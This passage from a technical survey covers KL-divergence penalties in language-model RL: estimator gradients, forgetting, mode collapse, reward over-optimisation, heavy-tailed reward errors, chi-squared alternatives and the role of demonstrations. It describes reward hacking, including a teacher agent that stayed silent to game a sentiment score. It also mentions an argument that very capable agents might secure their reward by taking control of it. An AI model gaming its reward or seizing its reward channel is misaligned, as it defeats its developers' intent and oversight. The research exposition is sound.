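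| λ | Reference is right half the time | Reference is right once in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.3% |
| 0.3 | 97% | 2.7% |
| 0.1 | Over 99.9% | 96% |
| 0.05 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

At λ = 0.0001, exp(1/λ) has more than 4,000 digits, so the penalty places no practical limit on accuracy. The optimum is almost exactly the reference policy restricted to its correct answers. If the reference is right with probability P, the optimum's divergence from it is ln(1/P), regardless of answer length. For a problem that the reference solves once in 1,000 attempts, the divergence is 6.9, and the penalty reduces the reward by only 0.0007.

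In principle, then, a model can become accurate without moving far. In practice, training moves it further, presumably because each update changes its answers to many problems at once. A very weak penalty can still discourage movement that earns no reward, and can determine which of several equally accurate policies the model learns.

*A Comedy of Estimators* tested stronger penalties, with λ from 0.05 to 1, in training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. Where training was stable, smaller values of λ gave higher scores, consistent with the table. The penalty was more useful in asynchronous training, where the copy of the model that generates answers lags behind the copy that learns from them. Training Qwen3-4B on an arithmetic puzzle at three levels of lag was unstable without a penalty, but stable with λ = 0.005 if the program computed the penalty in a suitable way.

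### Estimating the penalty

Training programs estimate the KL divergence from the responses they sample. The simplest estimator, K1, is ln(p/q), where p is the learner's probability for a sampled response and q is the reference's. Its average over the learner's responses is exactly KL(learner ‖ reference).

An estimator with the right average can still have the wrong gradient. A change in the network's weights alters the estimate k for each response, and also alters how often each response appears. The full gradient of the average is therefore

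∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇ln p],

where E is the average over the learner's responses. For K1, the first term is the average of ∇ln p, which is Σ p × (∇p/p) = ∇Σ p. This is zero because probabilities always sum to 1. All the useful information is in the second term.

Programs that subtract the estimate from the reward, as PPO does in RLHF, compute the second term, while those that add it to the loss and differentiate it automatically compute only the first. Tang and Munos found this mistake in several open-source projects and papers (*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, 2025). With K1 in the loss, the penalty adds noise to training but, on average, does not move the model toward the reference.

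GRPO usually puts a different estimator in the loss, K3, which equals q/p − 1 − ln(q/p). It has the same average as K1, is never negative, and is usually less noisy. Differentiating it token by token gives the gradient of KL(reference ‖ learner), the reverse of the intended order. *Scaling Up RL* writes its penalty with the learner first but estimates it with K3 in the loss. If the code follows the published formulas, the team tested something closer to a forward KL penalty.

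For example, suppose the learner takes the first of two actions 10% of the time and the reference takes it 90% of the time. The second column below shows how strongly each version pushes up the log odds of the first action, on average and per unit of λ. The third column gives the results from *A Comedy of Estimators*.

| Estimator and position | Push toward the first action | Training of language models |
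|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.40 | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.40 | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 0.80 | Stable |

Only the first row is the correct gradient. K3 is 5.8 for the first action, which the reference prefers, and 1.3 for the second, so subtracting K3 from the reward penalises the preferred action more and pushes the learner away from the reference. K1 instead adds 2.2 to the reward for the first action and deducts 2.2 for the second. The error from using K3 depends on how far the learner is from the reference. If the learner took the first action half the time, K3 in the reward would push it in the right direction, but with only about a quarter of the correct strength.

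Of the two stable versions, K1 in the reward performed better than K3 in the loss at λ = 0.05. The relative gains were 6% on mathematics and 19% on university physics, chemistry and biology for Qwen2.5-7B, and 16% and 4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A comparison between training with and without a KL penalty may therefore depend on which version the program used.

Tang and Munos point out that it is also a mistake to ignore the order of the tokens. An early token can lead to text where the learner departs further from the reference, and a gradient that treats each token separately leaves this out. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) addresses the noise instead. At each position, it computes the divergence exactly over all possible next tokens, rather than relying on the one sampled, and derives an unbiased gradient from this.

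### Forgetting

Training on a new task can erase abilities that the task doesn't use. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much models forget under supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or using software tools, and the robot model OpenVLA on picking up a can. To measure forgetting, they tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks and the robot on opening and closing drawers. They trained dozens of models with different settings so that they could compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task.

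Reinforcement learning left the old abilities almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task only by losing some of those abilities, most severely in mathematics.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting tracked the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task alone. In a small image-classification experiment, a quadratic curve in KL(start ‖ trained) accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). Reversing the order of the KL gave an R² of 0.93, while measures of how much the network's weights had changed reached at most 0.58. For the language models, R² was 0.71.

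The image experiment also provides evidence that this is more than a correlation. The task was to classify a digit as odd or even, and any output digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many labellings were equally accurate. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which of these was closest in KL to the starting network, and supervised training on it caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

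None of the reinforcement learning runs had an explicit KL penalty, so the penalty can't have kept the model close to its starting point or preserved its abilities. To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions. Two used on-policy sampling, which means learning from answers the current model generates, and two learned from a fixed set of answers. One method in each pair also learned from wrong answers. Both on-policy methods kept the model close to its starting point and preserved its abilities, including the one that was simply supervised training on the model's own correct answers. These effects therefore came from on-policy sampling, not from learning from wrong answers.

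They argue that on-policy training adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already gives, whereas training on outside examples can move the model arbitrarily far from where it started. They also prove that, with 0/1 rewards and under certain regularity conditions, policy gradient training converges to the accurate policy closest in KL divergence to the starting model. The experiments don't show whether an explicit penalty would reduce forgetting further, or whether the relationship holds for much larger models.

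Lambert attributes the difference to the direction of the KL divergence. Supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward divergence to its target, which spreads the model over the new data and takes probability away from old behaviour. Reinforcement learning minimises a reverse divergence and can move toward the new behaviour without disturbing the rest. As in DPO, one can also derive a reward from a desired policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) does this for a mixture of old and new behaviour, which is optimal if the reward equals λ ln(target/reference). Unlike this reward, a reward for the new task alone gives no incentive to keep old skills, so their survival depends on how close the trained model stays to the reference.

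However, reinforcement learning does not always preserve a model's abilities. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports severe forgetting during reasoning training, both with the usual reverse KL penalty and with no penalty. It recommends a forward KL penalty, which makes the model keep rehearsing answers from the starting model. This is compatible with the finding that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, since the smaller amount can still be large.

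### Variety of answers

A mathematics problem may have several good solutions, and a request for a story certainly has several good responses. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, ask whether the regularised objective even aims for a model that produces all of them. Under the exponential formula, the relative probability of two answers is

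p(y₁)/p(y₂) = [ q(y₁)/q(y₂) ] × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/λ ).

If the rewards are equal, the last factor is 1, and the ratio is the same as in the reference. A correct solution that is 15 times rarer than another under the reference stays 15 times rarer, whatever the value of λ. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the same is true with a forward KL penalty.

If the rewards differ, a weak penalty can turn a small gap in reward into a huge difference in probability. At λ = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the better answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as an equally common alternative. In one of their simulations, a common answer has a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one, with about 15% of its probability, has a reward of 1. The formula makes the two equally likely at λ = 0.13. As it predicts, the trained policy preferred the common answer at λ = 0.15 and the rarer one at λ = 0.10.

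The earlier argument from *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* that the penalty prevents collapse therefore holds only in the sense that no probability reaches zero, since an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will never appear in practice.

To spread probability evenly over good answers, GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward. Their method, called MARA, picks the good answer z that the reference considers most likely and gives every other good answer y the reward

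r(z) + λ ln( q(z)/q(y) ).

The bonus for rarer answers exactly offsets their lower probability under the reference, so q(y) exp(reward/λ) is the same for all good answers. At λ = 0.001, an answer 15 times rarer than z needs a bonus of only 0.0027. GX-Chen and colleagues report that this improved quality and variety in language models and in models that generate chemical structures. The model still has to produce a rare answer during training before the method can reward it. *SAGE* (2026) also argues that the reverse KL objective causes models to neglect rare but correct solutions, and proposes a way to search for them where the reference assigns little probability.

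The target distribution can't explain all the loss of variety in training. *The Choice of Divergence* found that training lowered Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, both with the usual penalty and without one. But at the regularised optimum for 0/1 rewards, every correct answer to a training problem becomes more likely by the same factor, so the model's chance of solving that problem in k attempts can't fall. The decline must come from how training proceeds, or from its effects on new problems.

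*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward, and treats the KL penalty as a way to counteract it. A small example supports this. Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Gradient ascent on the average reward, in small steps on the log probabilities, strengthens A faster because A appears more often. By the time the model is right 99% of the time, A is 24 times as likely as B, compared with 3 times at the start. The regularised optimum would keep the ratio at 3. The theorem from Shenfeld and colleagues also implies that the ratio stays at 3, but its argument treats training as a series of exact projections, which ordinary gradient steps don't carry out.

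The proposed correction divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, which removes the advantage of common outcomes. The penalty is then needed only to keep the model near its reference.

Results on forward KL are mixed. In *The Choice of Divergence*, a model used several styles of solution under a forward penalty but only one under a reverse penalty. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), reverse KL worked better than forward KL for Qwen3-1.7B-Base on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the outputs too random. More variety helps when a user can try many answers and check them, but it can lower the accuracy of a single attempt.

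### Do these results apply to learned rewards?

Liu and colleagues' argument for dropping the penalty depends on the checker being accurate, so it doesn't carry over to rewards learned from preferences. The accuracies in the table above also mean something different with a learned reward, because a small λ lets a model concentrate on whatever scores highest. A developer wants that when the scores come from a correct checker, but may not when they come from a model fitted to preferences.

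The problem of variety also changes, because a reward model seldom gives two good responses the same score, whereas two correct proofs both earn exactly 1. With a weak penalty, noise in the reward model's scores can be enough to remove one of the good responses almost entirely. The results on estimation still apply, because the gradient of the KL term doesn't depend on where the reward came from. Preference training also learns from the model's own answers, so it may share the advantage on forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues found, but they tested only rewards for success or failure.

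*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) directly compared resetting the reference with simply weakening the penalty. As the previous section showed, k rounds with resets lead to the same optimum as a single penalty of λ/k toward the original reference. The paper therefore tested lowering the penalty to λ/i in round i while keeping the original reference. This did better than a fixed λ but worse than resets. Using a penalty of λ/k from the beginning also did worse than resets.

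If training converges, the optimum is the same in each case, so the difference must come from the path the model takes. According to the paper, each reset keeps the model near a region where the reward model was reliable in the previous round, whereas a fading penalty toward the original reference lets it drift away. Training for longer between resets gave a better trade-off between divergence and the gold reward, a stand-in for the true reward, but took more compute.

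## Can a policy stay close to its demonstrations and still go wrong?

The KL penalty charges surprisingly little for making a rare behaviour common. Suppose that the reference gives a certain response to a prompt one time in a million. A policy that always gives it has a divergence from the reference of ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). At λ = 0.05, which Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, call standard for DPO, the penalty for this is 0.69. If the reward model overrates the response by 0.7, switching to it entirely pays. The exponential formula gives the probability of the response under the regularised optimum:

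| Amount by which the response is overrated | Probability at λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.6 | 14% |
| 0.7 | 55% |
| 0.8 | 90% |
| 1.0 | 99.8% |

Because the penalty is logarithmic, a response a thousand times rarer under the reference would add only 6.9 nats, or 0.35 in reward. The penalty also covers the whole response, so 13.8 nats over 1,000 tokens is 0.014 per token, which looks like a slight departure. A policy that gives the response 1% of the time, ten thousand times as often as the reference, has a divergence of only 0.08 nats.

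### Reward over-optimisation

This matters in practice only if reward models contain such errors and training finds them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward and had it label 100,000 pairs of responses. They fitted smaller reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to most of these labels, then optimised against the smaller models.

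The starting policies were GPT-3 models fine-tuned on demonstrations. Gao and colleagues improved them either with PPO or by best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest learned reward. The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the learned reward went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

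d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning, and d(α − βd) for best-of-n.

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger reward models had about the same α and a smaller β, so their peaks were higher and came at a larger d. If α/β rose from 2 to 3, for example, the divergence at the peak would rise from 7.4 to 55. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000 (a divergence of about 6), and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (a divergence of about 10).

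Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of different strengths, the gold reward at a given divergence stayed the same. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping training early would. It also raised the learned reward at a given divergence, which widened the gap between the two rewards. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings, and it comes from one set of models that are now old. If it holds more widely, the penalty limits how far a policy moves but does not make it better at a given distance.

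The same KL divergence can also have different effects depending on the training method and the model. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their peaks at almost the same divergence, but *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports less consistent results for Pythia models trained with an entropy bonus instead of a reference. At similar divergences, the 2.8-billion-parameter model over-optimised severely, while the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models showed no immediate collapse. A developer therefore can't assume that a KL budget that is safe for one model will be safe for another.

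Dropping the separate reward model doesn't prevent overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward. Correcting for response length did not eliminate the decline in win rates.

How large a divergence can a given number of comparisons support? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified model in which the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the gain in true reward is at most

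σ √( 2 min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } ),

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Picking the best of e^K random responses costs about K nats and gains about σ√(2K), which accounts for the first term. The second term is there because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and in this model they reveal nothing about any others.

Even if every response is relevant to every prompt (p = 1), going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the useful budget only from 7.1 to 13.3 nats, and the largest possible gain from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. A one-in-a-million response requires 13.8 nats, which is more than 300,000 comparisons can support. These figures are not a rule for setting budgets, because real reward models generalise between similar responses, which the independence assumption rules out.

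Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and learned reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The peak gold reward grew roughly as √(ln M), a formula that explained 95% to 99% of the variation across different numbers of comparisons. For the smallest model, ln M fitted about as well, so the evidence for very slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. The researchers used best-of-n sampling and reweighted stored responses with the exponential formula, but did not train a policy.

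None of this explains why the true reward would fall. Gao and colleagues consider a learned reward that equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise. If the true reward and the noise have equal variance, half of any gain in learned reward is a gain in true reward. The other half is noise, so the true reward rises more slowly than the learned reward but never declines. For it to decline, the errors must be more extreme than normally distributed noise or depend on the quality of the response.

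### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies extreme errors in the learned reward. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, for example as 1/x³. The paper proves that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference, a policy can have as high a learned reward as we like while diverging from the reference as little as we like.

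One such policy raises the total probability of responses scoring above a high threshold t to 1/t. These responses alone contribute at least 1 to the average learned reward. The table compares the regularisation penalty for two kinds of tail.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | KL if the old probability was 1/t³ | KL if the old probability was e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 0.68 |
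| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.99 |

In every case the average learned reward rises by about 1 to 1.5. As the threshold t rises, the policy's divergence from the demonstrations approaches zero with the heavy tail and 1 with the exponential tail. Raising the new probability to c/t makes the gain in reward c times as large, and with a heavy tail the divergence still approaches zero.

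If the true value is light-tailed, such a tiny divergence keeps its average close to the reference's. The policy therefore achieves an enormous learned reward with no real improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. The policy need not do worse than the reference in this case. But if the true value has a heavy lower tail, because a few responses do immense harm, the same construction shows that a small divergence does not limit the average loss either.

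No choice of λ solves the problem. The normalising constant Z in the exponential formula is the average of exp(r/λ) under the reference. For a heavy-tailed reward, this average is infinite at every λ, so the regularised objective has no maximum. But the theorem does not show that training would find these policies, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both keep growing.

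The preference guarantee of Tiapkin and colleagues assumes bounded rewards, which rule out heavy tails. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, responses given 0.1% of the time can add at most 0.001 to the average. But the one-in-a-million response at the start of this section needed to be overrated by only 0.7, so a bound prevents that kind of exploitation only if λ is also large compared with the range of the reward.

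Clipping a reward to a fixed range can also create errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades shares. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent with clipped rewards would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) instead proposes changing the penalty to a Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in probability more heavily. The paper proves that, for a broad class of heavy tails, a fixed limit on this divergence keeps the learned reward bounded.

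The penalty can also protect against errors in the reward when those errors are light-tailed. If the true value and the error are independent and normal, with variances v and x, the optimal policy under a penalty of weight λ raises the average true value by v/λ and the average error by x/λ. Weakening the penalty therefore always increases the average true value. Kwa and colleagues extend this to other light-tailed distributions, but they still assume that the error is independent of the true value.

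Light-tailed errors protect much less when they are not independent of true quality. In one of their examples, true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The learned reward is exact for responses more than one standard deviation from the mean, and for the rest it has a normal error with standard deviation 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Yet a learned score of 10 is far more likely to come from an ordinary response with an error of about five standard deviations than from a response that is truly ten standard deviations above the mean. Average quality therefore levels off at about one standard deviation above the mean, however high the selected scores are.

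To see which case applies, Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens each. They also used the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat. Most of the distributions looked roughly normal, although Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by only about 0.02.

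These results suggest that neither model has tails heavy enough for the theorem to apply. However, the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward does not guarantee a light-tailed error. The results also do not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues attribute it to dependence between a response's error and its true quality, since responses with large errors may have features that people dislike.

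### References that only predict the demonstrator

So far, the reference policy has been a good imitation and the reward has been at fault. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that the imitation itself can let a learner do things the demonstrator never would. Cloning keeps KL(demonstrator ‖ clone) small and the penalty keeps KL(learner ‖ clone) small, but neither limits KL(learner ‖ demonstrator). If the demonstrator never takes some action and the clone takes it one time in a thousand, a learner that copies the clone exactly has zero KL divergence from the clone but infinite KL divergence from the demonstrator.

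The gap is widest in unfamiliar situations, where a good predictor must be uncertain about what the demonstrator would do. The smoothed clone from the finite theory is an extreme case, since it acts at random there. With four actions, a learner can then choose any action with a penalty of at most ln 4 = 1.39 nats, or 0.07 in reward at λ = 0.05. The neural-network robot clones described earlier had the opposite fault of being far too certain away from their data.

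Cohen and colleagues prove a general result for an idealised imitator. The imitator considers every computer program that could be producing the demonstrator's actions, initially gives shorter programs more weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. Any such program can be modified by adding an instruction to switch, after some event that has never yet happened, to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. The original and modified programs make identical predictions until the event occurs, so the demonstrations give no evidence for one over the other.

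If the instruction adds b bits, the modified program keeps at least 2^(−b) times the weight of the original. A learner that waits for the event and then switches therefore incurs a divergence of at most about b ln 2 nats. For a 20-bit instruction, that is 13.9 nats, about the same as for the one-in-a-million response. A real instruction would be much longer, since it has to describe the event, the reward and a search for a good policy. But the bound stays the same however long the learner acts after switching.

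More demonstrations help very little. They rule out events that have already happened, but simple events that have not yet happened remain. Cohen and colleagues show that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The danger also depends on the premise that policies with nearly the maximum reward are harmful. Cohen and colleagues defend this premise for very capable agents, which might secure their reward by taking control of it. If the reward were accurate, the same freedom to pursue it would be harmless. The other main objection is that nobody can run the idealised imitator, and real language models may generalise differently from it.

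An experiment tested whether the argument matters in practice. It used the language model Mixtral-8x7B as the reference for an agent that played a teacher in written conversations. Mixtral also played the student. A small sentiment model scored the student's replies, and the agent earned more reward the more positive they were. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the policy's design capped its total divergence from the reference at 10 or 20 nats.

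With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then usually said nothing either, and an empty reply was scored as neutral, 0.5. The teacher used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent only part of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, silence was at least as frequent, although the divergence per token was lower.

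GPT-3.5-turbo, used as a judge, preferred the untrained model to the 10-nat agents in 85% of comparisons and to the 20-nat agents in 89%. A divergence of 10 nats again corresponds to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep silent in this way. This suggests that the agent was further from real teachers than from the model of them.

The experiment confirms that a learner can push an imitator into a simple pattern and then continue that pattern with little further divergence from the imitator. It does not test the claim that policies with nearly the maximum reward are simple to describe, and it produced bad teaching rather than a catastrophe. The evidence is also thin, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the team discarded because the agent had not learned to earn much reward.

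The proposed remedy is a reference policy that asks a person for help when it is uncertain. It keeps a set of models that are plausible given the demonstrations, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one model gives action A a probability of 0.7 and action B 0.3, while another gives each action 0.5. The reference policy then gives A 0.5 and B 0.3, which leaves a 0.2 probability of asking for help.

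If the true demonstrator is among the plausible models, this reference never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. A learner's divergence from the reference is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting divergence from the reference also limits divergence from the demonstrator. Under such a limit, the learner can't do anything the demonstrator never does. Requests for help become rare over time, because the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum.

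Nobody has tested this reference, since Cohen and colleagues know of no practical way to compute it. An obvious approximation is to train several models and take the lowest probability, but the researchers hesitate to recommend it where mistakes could be catastrophic, because the models might all miss the same possibility.

### Is KL the wrong penalty?

Huang and colleagues locate the weakness in the KL divergence itself, in the case where a learner has a fixed set of comparisons and can't collect more. Their alternative is the chi-squared divergence,

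χ²(p ‖ q) = ½ Σ q(a) ( p(a)/q(a) − 1 )².

For a policy that always gives the one-in-a-million response, it is about 500,000, compared with a KL of 13.8.

The reason for choosing this divergence is that it measures how badly reward errors can grow when the policy changes. Let s be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward on the reference's responses, and D the learner's chi-squared divergence from the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the learner's average error is at most s√(1 + 2D). Subtracting a penalty of λD leaves

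s√(1 + 2D) − λD ≤ s²/(2λ) + λ/2,

however far the learner moves. In the opening example, where one response in a million is overrated by 0.7 and the rest are scored correctly, s is just 0.0007. At λ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.025. Under the KL penalty, the optimum gives the overrated response 55% of the time, so its average error is 0.38.

Their method, χPO, needs only a small change to DPO. It replaces ln(p/q) in the DPO loss with p/q + ln(p/q) and clips large differences. This is equivalent to penalising the chi-squared and KL divergences together. In the opening example, the optimal policy under the combined penalty gives the overrated response about 12 times in a million instead of 55% of the time. However, the penalty would hold back a rare response just as firmly if it really were better by 0.7.

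Huang and colleagues prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the reference covers adequately, even if other policies are poorly covered. They illustrate the difference from DPO with an example that has four possible responses. Half the time, the reference gives a safe response worth 0.5. It gives each of two risky responses, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, once in 2,000 times, and otherwise gives a fourth response worth 0. In a dataset of 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither risky response appears, and the learner may then get their values the wrong way round. If it does, at λ = 0.05 the KL-regularised optimum gives the risky response worth 0 96% of the time, while χPO's combined penalty keeps this to 0.5%.

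A stronger KL penalty would also work in this small example. At λ = 0.145, the optimal policy gives the safe response 94% of the time and loses only 0.03. Huang and colleagues need a more complicated example to show that sometimes no value of λ is satisfactory.

They also compared the two methods on summarising Reddit posts, using a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows how often each method's summaries beat a baseline, averaged over three runs.

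| λ | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting, in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO does better when training goes on too long or the penalty is too weak, so a poor choice of either setting does less harm. Huang and colleagues describe the tests as preliminary. At the same λ, χPO also stays closer to the reference than DPO does, so part of its advantage may come from a stronger penalty.

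Later theory partly supports using a KL penalty. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) describes results for single decisions that combine a KL penalty with pessimistic reward estimates. In these results, the data need to cover only one good policy, and the factor exponential in 1/λ that Wu and colleagues found for greedy sampling does not appear. Without pessimism, avoiding that factor requires data that cover every policy.

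The exponential factor grows with episode length. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) proves a guarantee without pessimism that contains the factor exp(H(H + 1)/λ), where H is the number of steps. For ten steps, this factor is about 60,000 at λ = 10 and about 6 × 10⁴⁷ at λ = 1. KL can therefore be enough for offline data if something else accounts for uncertainty in the reward. The chi-squared penalty accounts for that uncertainty by itself.

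### Faults in the demonstrations

A policy can also go wrong by staying close to demonstrators who were wrong. Suppose that 5% of the example responses contain a fault. If the fault doesn't affect the learned reward, the regularised optimum also produces it in 5% of responses, whatever the value of λ. If the learned reward is 0.5 lower for faulty responses, their share at the optimum falls to 3.1% at λ = 1 and to about two in a million at λ = 0.05.

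A weak penalty is clearly better for removing this fault, but it does so by changing the odds by a factor of 22,000. The same factor raises the probability of a response overrated by 0.5 from one in a million to 2%. The penalty does not distinguish a correction from an exploited error, because both are departures from the reference that the learned reward favours. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same dilemma, in which staying close to a poor reference limits the final policy and loosening the penalty lets it exploit mistakes in the reward.

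The theory in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* avoids the dilemma by assuming that the expert is nearly optimal. Cohen and colleagues assume less, requiring the demonstrator to be trustworthy only about the particular outcomes a developer wants to prevent. Their cautious reference would still permit any harmful action the demonstrator sometimes takes. A chi-squared penalty keeps the learner close to common behaviour, good or bad, which makes it harder to replace a common mistake with a rare but better response.

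Correcting the demonstrators' mistakes requires information from another source, usually the people who compare responses. These people may notice mistakes they would have made themselves, since judging a summary is often easier than writing one. But if they share the demonstrators' blind spots, the learned reward will not penalise the resulting mistakes, and recalibrating the reward with the same demonstrations would not reveal them either.

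## Should demonstrations enter as a reference, a training loss or a reward?

When demonstrations are used only to clone a reference policy, they affect later training only through that clone. If the clone misses something, reinforcement learning can't recover it from the demonstrations. A developer can instead keep using the demonstrations during later training, through a supervised loss or through the reward.

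For a given prompt, let p be the learner, q the reference, r the learned reward, y the learner's response and y_d a demonstrated one. In their simplest forms, the three options are:

| Demonstrations enter as | The learner maximises | What later training keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | average r(y) − λ KL(p ‖ q) | The clone's probabilities |
| Training loss | average r(y) + μ × average ln p(y_d) | Each demonstrated response |
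| Target for the reward | −average ( r(y) − r(y_d) )² | The score of each demonstration |

Here μ is the weight on the supervised loss. Developers can also combine these terms.

### A demonstrated response with a low score

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the demonstrator always gives the first. The clone gives that response 90% of the time, a plausible alternative 9% of the time and an odd response 1% of the time. The reward model scores them 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively. The table shows the optimal policy under each objective.

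| Method | Demonstrated | Plausible | Odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, λ = 1 | 84% | 14% | 3% |
| Reference, λ = 0.1 | 0.4% | 6% | 94% |
| Loss, μ = 0.1 | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Both, λ = 0.1 and μ = 0.1 | 23% | 4% | 73% |

With the loss alone, moving a little probability from the odd response to the demonstrated one lowers the average score in proportion to the gap between their scores. It also raises the loss term, at a rate of μ/p(y_d). The two effects balance when

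p(y_d) = μ / gap,

provided that the gap is larger than μ. Halving μ to 0.05 lowers the demonstrated response's share from 10% to 5%. Halving λ to 0.05 under the reference method lowers it from 0.4% to about one in five million.

The difference comes from the order of the arguments in the KL divergence. As in cloning, the supervised loss becomes infinite if the learner gives a demonstrated response zero probability. But a learner that always gives the odd response, which the clone gives 1% of the time, has a divergence from the clone of only ln 100, or about 4.6.

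The loss therefore protects against a reward model that scores the demonstrations too low. It lowers the average score by μ, however large the gap, because the learner produces the demonstrated response a fraction μ/gap of the time and loses the gap each time. If the reward model is right and the demonstration is poor, the learner loses this score for no benefit and keeps a bad response. The loss also doesn't distinguish between the other two responses, so the odd one gets all the remaining probability, although the clone made the plausible one nine times as likely.

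### A supervised loss in preference training

Ouyang and colleagues (2022) trained their instruction-following models, InstructGPT, with an objective that combined the score, the KL penalty and a multiple of the average log probability of passages from the original pretraining data. This added loss on pretraining text was meant to limit the damage that preference training did to performance on standard language tasks. The labellers' demonstrations still entered only through the supervised model.

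Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give a theoretical reason to add a supervised loss to DPO. They start from a form of pessimism. An imaginary adversary chooses the reward function, and the learner chooses the policy that does best against it. The adversary minimises

η × [ learner's reward − baseline's reward − λ KL(learner ‖ reference) ] + preference loss,

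where the preference loss measures how badly the reward explains the human comparisons, and η sets how much the adversary cares about hurting the learner. The baseline is some fixed source of responses. It has to be there because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

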